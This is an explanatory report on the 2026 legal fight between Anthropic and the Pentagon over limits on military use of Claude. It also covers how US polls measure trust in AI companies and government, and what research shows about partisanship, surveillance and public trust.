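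On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

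The government had also appealed Lin's first, temporary order from March. Both sides asked the appeals court in California to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to hear the case.

### Who should set the limits

In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed about who should weigh the risks, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance.

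This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over Anthropic's board. If an army bought AI from ten companies and each set its own limits, officers would have to remember during a battle which rules applied to which tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

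The best evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A general would have good reason to object to calling a supplier during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic asked for any wider role in approving operations, and Amodei publicly accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

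Anthropic's argument is mostly about the word "lawful", because surveillance law predates what AI can do. An agency might, for example, use a model like Claude to analyse purchased location records for everyone in a city without breaking a law, so an "all lawful uses" clause would allow it. The government's own lawyers would usually decide first what was lawful, often in secret.

The argument about weapons, unlike the one about surveillance, depends on Claude's reliability. Anthropic knows more than the department about how its models fail, but less about what a battlefield requires. The argument should weaken as models improve, whereas better models make the surveillance problem worse.

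The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, but it also argues that people's privacy should depend on statute rather than on a company's choice. A company can change its mind, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during these negotiations. Its limit on surveillance also protected only Americans. A statute would bind every agency and cover every supplier's model, and courts could enforce it. But Congress still hasn't restricted the government's purchases of personal data, and until it does, a contract may be the only written limit on some of these uses.

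The two sides' principles conflict less than their statements do. An elected government can decide what its army needs, a company can decide what it is willing to sell, and if they can't agree, the government can buy elsewhere. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used statute instead. The department replies that dropping its own contract wouldn't have kept Claude out of its contractors' software. That could justify a rule for those contractors' military work, but not banning Claude from the Treasury or threatening companies that dealt with Anthropic on other matters.

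### How much of a check the limits were

Anthropic's limits would have done little to stop a department determined to break them. To enforce them, Anthropic would need to know how the military was using Claude, but it can't see what military users ask. The military version records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the system can't block anything. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company can't enforce by technical means. If officials had used Claude to watch millions of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a leak or a newspaper, too late to prevent the harm.

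Even then, it would have had few options. It couldn't have switched the model off, but it could have sued for breach of contract or refused to supply the next version, while the department went on using the version it had.

The limits still had some value. Many officials follow contracts even when nobody is monitoring them, and their lawyers would have had to explain why a forbidden use was allowed. An employee who objected could have pointed to a signed document. The department's efforts to remove the limits also suggest it expected them to matter, though it may simply have objected to the principle.

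Training can restrain a model where a contract can't, but that also worried the D.C. Circuit. A developer that could reliably stop its model from helping with illegal surveillance might also stop it by mistake during a lawful mission. The department can reduce that danger by testing each model before installing it, but the same tests would let the department reject any model that refused too much.

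A contract like this is hard for a supplier to enforce. Without access to the military's systems, a supplier has almost no way to find out whether the customer is keeping to the terms except by asking questions. During the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude in a comment to another software supplier. Michael's memo later listed that question among the reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. Michael never said exactly what the concern was, and Amodei told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

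Other developers now know what harm they might face for raising a similar question. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. Competition also gave the department leverage, because it could turn to OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, do without the best models or ask Congress for the power to override them. But such an agreement among competitors would also be dangerous, because a few companies acting together could dictate terms to an elected government on other matters too.

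## How trust and anxiety about AI power are measured

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI, but most of their questions cover related topics, such as worry about the technology or confidence in the companies that make it. They seldom ask who should have power over AI.

### What the questions are about

In the best-known question, which measures anxiety, Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 US adults were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited. The concerned group's reasons could include lost jobs, fake videos or data centres' electricity use, some of which have little to do with who controls AI.

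Other questions measure confidence in institutions. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Of these adults, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government and 59 percent had little or none in the companies. The margin of error was 1.6 points.

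Fewer survey questions are about who should decide. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a job, a loan or a prisoner's parole without human supervision. The survey doesn't show which people the public would want to supervise.

In a question from 13 November, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked people to rate the leaders of major AI companies. The answers can show whether people believe those leaders deserve trust, but not whether that belief is correct.

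### How the answer options change the result

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples, meaning the pollsters chose people at random and every member of the population had a known chance of selection.

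| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle option | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June, 3,488 adults | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good | 55% | None | 34% |
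| Ipsos, October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | None | 42% |

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, however the questions were worded, but the wording affected the size of the gap. Pew got almost six negative answers for every positive one, while Ipsos got 1.4.

Much of the difference probably comes from the middle option. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did. Quinnipiac didn't offer that answer, and its negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's and its positive share 25 points higher. This suggests that people with mixed feelings favour AI at least as often as they oppose it when a pollster makes them choose. Someone who saw only Pew's six-to-one ratio would think Americans were more hostile to AI than they are.

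The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about society, Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and they surveyed different people. A pollster would have to offer a middle option to a random half of a single sample to isolate its effect. Pew similarly varies the order of its answers, rotating "more excited" and "more concerned" so that neither benefits from always being listed first. It keeps the middle option last.

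The wording of the middle option may also affect how many people choose it. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 adult citizens about AI's effects on society, and 16 percent answered "neither positive nor negative". More than twice that share chose Annenberg's middle answer, "equal". Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and destroy jobs could choose "equal", but "neither" sounds as if AI will have little effect. YouGov also recruits its respondents differently from Annenberg, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

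A gap between two answers in the same survey is a more reliable example, because differences in date or respondents can't explain it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that Ipsos asked the same people about AI's effect on society and on them personally. 57 percent thought it was bad for society, while 49 percent thought it was bad for them and 50 percent thought it was good for them. At least 8 percent of respondents therefore consider AI bad for society but not for themselves.

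Changes in wording can also distort a trend. The share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. But in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first described them as learning human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew later dropped that rather tame description but still treats the results as one series. Some of the 15-point rise may come from the change in wording. Most people in 2021 had also never used a chatbot, so "AI" would have brought different things to mind even with the same wording.

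Other polls suggest that the rise hasn't been steady. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Whether a reporter finds a sharp turn against AI or almost no change therefore depends on whether the comparison starts in 2025 or 2023.

### Lists and "not sure"

People often choose a word from a list that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious," 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical." In June, when a Fox News poll asked voters to describe AI in their own words, only 12 percent mentioned caution or distrust. The gap reflects the question format more than a change in opinion over the ten weeks between the polls, because YouGov's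 respondents only had to tick boxes and could tick as many as they liked.

In its Anthropic Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) measured hopes and fears about AI differently. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases such as cancer. They could flag as many of 20 harms as they wanted, and 64 percent were worried about job loss. Because only hopes were limited to three choices, these figures don't show that fear of unemployment is more widespread than hope for a cure, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two. The 64 percent also includes people who were only somewhat worried, since Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points on a five-point scale as worried.

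Questions about the speed of AI development give steadier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of adults chose "too quickly", 19 percent "about the right pace", 2 percent "too slowly" and 16 percent "not sure". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64 percent said development was too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8 percent said it was too slow, which leaves almost nobody undecided.

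The share answering "too quickly" was nearly the same in both polls, even though far more people were unsure in Pew's. The AP-NORC poll may not have offered a "not sure" option, in which case undecided people seem to have mostly chosen the other two answers. Or people may have made up their minds in the seven months between the polls. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found a higher share, 71 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These questions show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but they don't measure whom Americans would trust to slow it down.

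### How much trust counts as trust

Pew's two confidence questions had five levels of confidence and a "not sure" option:

| Confidence, February 2026 | Government, to regulate AI effectively | Companies, to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

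The headline figures of 67 and 59 percent are each the sum of the fourth and fifth rows. Pew leaves "some" out of them, which is reasonable, but other pollsters count it as trust. Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025) reported that 31 percent of Americans had "some" or "a lot" of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. Semafor reported that the figure for 2026 was 27 percent.

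In Pew's survey, 33 percent of people trusted AI companies if the answer "some" counts as trust, as it does in Gallup's method, and 8 percent if it doesn't. Two newspapers could therefore report very different levels of trust from the same answers.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University conducted a telephone poll about trust in the leaders of AI companies, rather than in the companies themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3 percent of adults had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 percent had some, and 74 percent had not much or none. When "some" trust is counted, the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac surveys put trust between 24 and 33 percent, which is fairly close given that their questions differed. Strong trust is rare in both surveys that report it separately.

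It is harder to say whether Americans trust companies more than the government, as Pew's figures seem to suggest, because Pew asked about a different task for each. A person might doubt both that Congress could pass a sensible law and that companies would behave well without one. Low confidence in the government to regulate "effectively" could come from people who think it will do too little, will do too much, or doesn't understand computers. Someone who thinks the government is too incompetent to regulate AI may have little fear of the government's power.

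Anthropic asked only whom people trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This comes closer to measuring trust as a willingness to leave a decision to someone else. Of those asked, 43 percent trusted independent experts, 20 percent international bodies, 20 percent the federal government, 19 percent state and local government, and 15 percent AI companies. Companies came last, the reverse of the order in Pew's survey. Both results could be right, since a person may expect a company to use AI responsibly and still not want it to make decisions for everyone.

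The percentages in Anthropic's survey add up to more than 100, so respondents could name more than one institution they trust. They could also answer "don't know" or skip the question, and Anthropic counted those people in the total. The 85 percent who didn't say they trust AI companies therefore don't necessarily distrust them.

The 43 percent for independent experts also calls for some caution, because "independent" and "expert" are both favourable words, while "AI companies" and "the federal government" name organisations with known faults. Real experts have employers, funders and political opinions, and people might trust a particular panel of them much less.

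An institution's rank also depends on what else is on the list. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. AI companies scored negative, but higher than some others on the list. A finding that the public trusts AI companies least means least among the institutions the pollster included.

Some survey questions about trust in AI don't mention institutions. In the Rutgers survey, 46 percent of adults were confident that AI would act in the public interest, much higher than any of the figures for companies. But AI systems behave largely as their developers train them to, and the people who deploy them decide what they are used for. Respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that helped them with a letter rather than the company that could change it. A government could cite the 46 percent as evidence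 of public support for an AI welfare system, even though the figure doesn't measure trust in that government.

### What a margin of error covers

Anthropic's sample was enormous. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 or over in November and December 2025, about ten times as many as Pew surveyed in February. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. A margin of error is the range within which a result would fall in 95 out of 100 random samples, measured from the true figure. For a simple random sample, the standard formula uses a share of 50 percent, which gives the widest margin:

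1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 51,993) = 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points.

The reported margin is larger because the sample wasn't a simple random one. Anthropic wanted results for every state, so YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in a few small ones, including Wyoming. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. For the national result to be representative, each Californian in the sample would have to count roughly 30 times as much as each person from Wyoming. The national figure then depends heavily on the people with large weights, and people from small states add less information than they would in a simple random sample.

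Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, the square of the ratio between the actual margin and the simple one. Here it is (0.6 ÷ 0.43)², or about 1.95, so Anthropic's sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 27,000 people. Because 0.6 is rounded, the design effect could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.3.

Weighting also increases the margin of error in smaller surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its 1,320 respondents. The formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points at that sample size, and multiplying by the square root of 1.67 gives the published 3.48.

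The most serious possible error in Anthropic's survey is that the people who took part may not be representative, and neither margin of error (0.43 or 0.6) covers this. The formula assumes that chance alone decided who took part, but YouGov's panel is opt-in, made up of people who chose to join. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it won't help if people who join online panels like technology more than their neighbours do.

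Suppose 10 percent of all Americans trusted AI companies, but 15 percent of panel members did. A survey of 52,000 panel members would put the figure at about 15 percent, with a margin of error of less than one point, and the true value would be far outside that range. A random sample of 1,000 Americans would give a figure near 10 percent, with a margin of roughly 2 points. The smaller survey would be closer to the truth, and its margin of error would better reflect how far off it might be.

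Weighting can correct some of this bias. Anthropic weighted its results by state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. If the panel had too few people without degrees, the answers of those it did have would count for more. But this assumes that panel members without degrees think like people without degrees who would never join a panel.

Opt-in surveys can greatly overstate how many people hold a rare opinion, because some people on opt-in panels answer carelessly to collect a reward. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3 percent did. Careless answers would usually distort the figure for a common opinion less.

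There is no direct measure of the bias in Anthropic's survey, but two findings suggest its direction. In Annenberg's survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Anthropic found that people who used AI daily for both work and personal life trusted every institution more. If its online panel contained too many of these users, even the 15 percent figure for AI companies would be too high.

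Probability samples can also be biased, because most people invited to join a randomly recruited panel refuse, and those who accept may differ from the rest. Pollsters weight these surveys too, but the published margins of error don't cover that bias either. Pollsters do choose whom to invite at random, though, so volunteers can't add themselves to the panel.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It is one of the companies the trust question is about, it chose the questions and the possible answers, and it presented the results alongside its own policy proposals. The low score for AI companies doesn't flatter Anthropic, but it could still be useful to the company, which wants Congress to adopt rules it has helped to write. Anthropic's published summary doesn't give the full wording of the trust question, so outsiders can't judge from it whether the wording favoured any answer. An independent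 pollster could settle much of the doubt by asking a random sample the same question.

### Questions that come closer to power

In June 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether big technology companies or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 percent chose the companies and 47 percent chose the government. In 2019, 35 percent chose the companies and 58 percent chose the government.

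The poll's margin of error is 3 points for each answer's share. The margin for the gap between the two shares is about twice as large, because a sample with too many people giving one answer usually has too few giving the other. The companies' 5-point lead in 2026 could therefore be due to chance, but the 28-point swing since 2019 is several times larger than sampling error would explain. The evidence that many more voters now see technology companies as the greater threat is stronger than the evidence that this is now the more common view.

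Fox's Democratic pollster, Chris Anderson, interpreted the change as worry that rapid growth has concentrated too much power in institutions outside public control. Some voters surely think that, but the question was about threats to the country, which need not involve concentrated power. A parent might choose technology companies because of social media's effects on teenagers, and a factory worker because of automation. Voters also had to choose between technology companies and government, though some of the most worrying cases involve both, such as an agency buying phone records from a data broker.

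The same poll found that 79 percent of voters felt they controlled the technology in their lives, while 20 percent felt it controlled them. The result was about the same nearly 30 years ago. These answers probably reflect everyday experience, such as being able to put down a phone, but a driver has no similar control over a licence-plate camera and may not know it is there.

Other questions cover only part of the subject. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. The first answer covers misuse by terrorists and fraudsters as well as by presidents. In the October Ipsos survey, 54 percent saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, which is a concern about who gets the money rather than who makes the decisions.

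The most direct question about who should control powerful AI comes from researchers at the think tank RAND. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. They asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. People could choose one of six arrangements, which appeared in random order:

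- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a partnership between government and business
- a partnership of several countries
- no oversight

They could also choose "none of the above", which was the most popular answer. Among people who picked one of the six, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could just as well mean that people considered all the options and trusted none of them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults said neither political party could be trusted to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. That answer, again the most popular, explicitly expressed distrust. If many of RAND's respondents meant the same thing, the survey shows less support for partnerships than for rejecting every option. A separate "don't know"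 option would have distinguished distrust from having no opinion.

The wording "manage and operate" is another problem, because Sargent and colleagues interpret the answers as views about oversight, and an organisation that operates an AI system has much more power than one that inspects it. A respondent who wanted companies to run the systems and a government agency to check them could not say so. The question also allowed only one answer, so an institution that was everyone's second choice would have scored zero.

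"Partnership" sounds like shared power, which may be why people liked it. But it could mean dozens of countries with equal votes or one government and one company running a secret project together. The survey provides decent evidence that Americans who have a preference are wary of giving one government or one company sole charge of powerful AI, but it can't show what rules they would want a partnership to follow.

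These opinions may also be less settled than the percentages suggest. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, but the correlation between each person's two answers was only 0.64, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no relationship. Many people had changed their answers, but the changes largely cancelled out. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, a third of people weren't sure. Answers about an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a multinational partnership to run AI systems, would probably be even less stable.

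A better question about concentrated power would specify a decision, who makes it and whether anyone could overrule them. A pollster could ask whether an AI company should choose which organisations get early access to a model that can break into computers, and tell a random half of the sample that excluded organisations could appeal to an independent body. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in their existing views of AI and the company, so any difference in their answers would show how much the appeal mattered to people.

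## What raises and lowers trust in those who hold power

A poll can show that trust has fallen, but to find out why, a researcher needs to know what trust would have been without the suspected cause. Randomised experiments are best for this because chance decides, for example, who hears about an abuse of power. It also helps to follow the same people through a sudden event that some welcome and others dread. Comparisons between countries, or between national polls taken years apart, are weaker evidence because many other things differ too.

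### Who governs

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI more than Democrats did. By February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term, the parties had swapped places, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
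| The government, to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |

The share of all adults with little or no confidence in the government rose only from 62 to 67 percent, because confidence moved in opposite directions among supporters of the two parties.

Views of companies also split along party lines, although no election had changed who ran them, perhaps because some people now see AI companies as the president's allies. But party loyalty isn't the only influence. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 35 percent in 2026, even though their party was in power.

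AI and the government's policy on it changed a great deal between Pew's two surveys, so these figures alone can't show that the change of president caused the reversal. *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova et al., 2026) provides better evidence because it surveyed the same Americans seven times, from three weeks before the election to 16 weeks after it. It measured trust with six statements about American democracy, the government and the media. Over the whole period, trust rose by 0.75 standard deviations among Trump voters and fell by 0.78 among people who had voted for someone else. A rise of that size would move a person from the middle of the sample to above roughly three quarters of it.

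Much of the change came before the new government had done anything. By the time the result was known, trust had risen by about half a standard deviation among Trump voters and fallen by about 0.3 standard deviations among the others, judging from Stavrova et al.'s estimated monthly rates. Biden remained president for another ten weeks, with the same officials and laws. The later changes are harder to interpret, because Trump's opponents may have been reacting to what his administration did. The study covers a single, unusually bitter election, but it is strong evidence that people's trust in institutions depends partly on who is about to run them.

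Gallup's polls suggest that this dependence has grown. In the 1970s, an average of 49 percent of people who identified with the party opposing the president trusted the executive branch, compared with 7 percent this decade (Gallup, *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control*, 2025). Among the president's supporters, trust has risen from 75 to 87 percent, although the Watergate scandal probably lowered the earlier figure. In September 2025, 92 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats trusted the executive branch.

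Independents are a useful comparison group because neither party's win is a win for them. Their trust in the government didn't change meaningfully between 2024 and 2025. If the government had visibly become much more or less trustworthy, their trust should have changed too. But their average could hide opposite changes among independents who lean towards different parties.

Researchers disagree about whether the president's party affects trust in government more among conservatives or liberals. Earlier work by Morisi, Jost and Singh, described in LSE's *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents* (2019), found a larger effect among conservatives. In one long-running survey, conservatives' trust was 7 percentage points higher under a like-minded president, compared with 1 point for liberals. In another, the figures were 16 and 10 points. *Origin of (a)symmetry*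 (2025) finds that the effect has grown since 1974, and faster among Democrats, partly because highly educated people, who show it more strongly, have moved to the left. Recent figures in Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* fit the newer finding. Between May 2024 and September 2025, the share who trusted the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 33 to 5 percent among liberal Democrats and rose from 7 to 26 percent among conservative Republicans.

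Partisanship also affects how much government surveillance people accept. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats found the National Security Agency's surveillance acceptable. In June 2013, under Barack Obama, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats did, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013). The questions described different programmes. In 2006 the agency was listening to suspects' calls without court approval, and in 2013 it was collecting millions of people's phone records under secret court orders. Democrats may have cared more than Republicans about court approval, but that would hardly explain why Republicans became less accepting.

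Republicans and Democrats have become equally concerned about AI, but they differ on which government they trust to regulate it. In 2021, 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the share of Republicans was higher. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 51 and 50 percent (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In a separate survey that March, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

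### Country

Trust differs as much between countries as between American parties. An Ipsos survey of 30 countries in spring 2025 asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54 percent did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81 percent, followed by Indonesia, at 76 percent. It was lowest in the United States, at 31 percent, just below Japan and Hungary.

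Hungary's position at the bottom and Switzerland's 55 percent don't fit a pattern of higher trust in less democratic countries. Countries also differ in wealth, government performance and how readily people agree with a survey's statements, so the ranking is weak evidence about what causes trust. The American figure also depends on the question, since 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively in the Pew survey of March 2025.

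China isn't in the Ipsos ranking of governments, but Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) compared Chinese opinion of facial recognition with opinion in three Western countries. In *Between security and convenience*, they report a 2019 online survey of 6,633 people, in which 67 percent of respondents in China accepted the technology, compared with 50 percent in Britain, 48 percent in the United States and 38 percent in Germany. They excluded the 8 percent who had never heard of it, and their sample was probably younger and keener on technology than the general population.

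Approval was even higher for China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people for their behaviour. Local governments run some of these systems, and companies run others, mostly as commercial rating schemes. In Kostka's earlier survey, about 80 percent of people approved, and Good Authority reports that only 1 percent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated people in cities approved most strongly. *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (Kostka, 2019) suggests that they saw the systems as a source of benefits and a way to encourage honest dealing, rather than as an invasion of privacy.

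Trust in a system is easy to maintain if people don't know that it covers them, and many of these people didn't know. In the same survey, 43 percent lived in a place with a government-run pilot, but only 11 percent of those people knew they were part of one, according to MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*.

Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether learning about the repressive use of China's social credit system changes support for it. They randomly assigned 750 students at three Chinese universities to read about its use against people such as drunk drivers, its use against a citizen who had criticised the government, both, or neither. Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* reports that learning about the repressive use lowered support by 12 percent, or a little under one point from an average of 7.5 out of 10. Students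 who relied entirely on state media reacted more strongly. Reading only about the system's use for public order made no difference, perhaps because the students had already heard about it. The researchers also examined about 650 state media reports and found that 2.8 percent were at all negative.

Because the students were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that controlling information can sustain support for surveillance. But they came from elite universities and may not react as other people do. Students who had just read that the system punishes critics had a new reason not to criticise it in a survey, so support may have fallen more than their answers showed.

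### How a list experiment estimates hidden opinion

People living under authoritarian rule may hide their views in surveys because they fear punishment. They can't be sure who will see their answers, and saying that they trust the government is safe. Kostka's team thought that respondents were answering honestly about social credit because in-depth interviews gave similar results. The interviews are only limited reassurance, since someone who is afraid to criticise the government in a survey may be more afraid to do so in person.

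A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show one group three harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. They ask the other group the same question but add a sensitive statement to the list, such as "I trust the central government".

Suppose the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.6 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 60 percent of people agree with it. If 90 percent say they agree when asked directly, about 30 percent of the population is hiding its opinion.

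This protection has a price in precision. If the number of statements that people choose has a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9² ÷ 1,000 + 0.9² ÷ 1,000) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if 90 percent agreed. The protection also disappears for anyone who agrees with all four statements or none, because the total then reveals their answer. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

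In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments in two online surveys in 2020. About 94 percent of people supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with between 65 and 70 percent in the list experiments. Nearly 40 percent indicated through the lists that fear of repression kept them from protesting, but when asked directly, only 8 percent of those who wouldn't protest gave fear as their reason.

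Carter and colleagues regard their estimates of support as upper limits because some respondents may still have worried about online surveillance. Other studies find much less concealment. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that in a 2018 survey, 90.4 percent of respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly, compared with an estimated 76.7 percent in a list experiment. It also found that people who care more about making a good impression exaggerated their trust more, which suggests that some answers reflect politeness as well as fear.

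Concealment can reverse a comparison between groups. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of China's Han majority seemed less supportive of Xi than ethnic minorities, who face more repression. In the list experiments, the Han were about 20 percentage points more supportive. Lü et al. warn that it is hard to know in advance whether concealment will make a factor's effect on trust look larger or smaller than it is. Concealment also makes the country rankings hard to interpret, because a high figure could reflect real confidence in one country and caution in another. Even so, both Chinese studies found that most people supported the leadership after correcting for concealment, so fear doesn't explain all of the difference between China and the West.

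### What the Snowden disclosures changed

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 were sudden and heavily publicised, so they seem like an ideal test of whether exposing an abuse lowers trust. At first, many Americans weren't paying attention. In Pew's survey of 6–9 June, 27 percent of adults, and only 12 percent of those under 30, were following the news about the phone-records programme very closely, and 56 percent of adults found the programme acceptable.

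A week later, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 48 percent approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 47 percent disapproved. Pew had changed the question, so the lower approval figure does not show that support fell rapidly. When Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the data collection again in July, 50 percent approved and 44 percent disapproved, so the intervening weeks of revelations had barely affected this measure. Broader attitudes did change. For the first time since Pew began asking in 2004, more Americans worried that anti-terrorism policies restricted civil liberties too much than worried that they protected the country too little. By January 2014, after further leaks, another Pew poll found that 40 percent approved of the programme and 53 percent disapproved.

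People's behaviour may be better evidence of fear than their answers. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, which he took from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising before June 2013. They then dropped by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method of comparison, and kept falling. The other groups of articles he used for comparison didn't show the same pattern. Reading about al-Qaeda is legal, so the drop suggests that surveillance can discourage people from informing themselves about public affairs.

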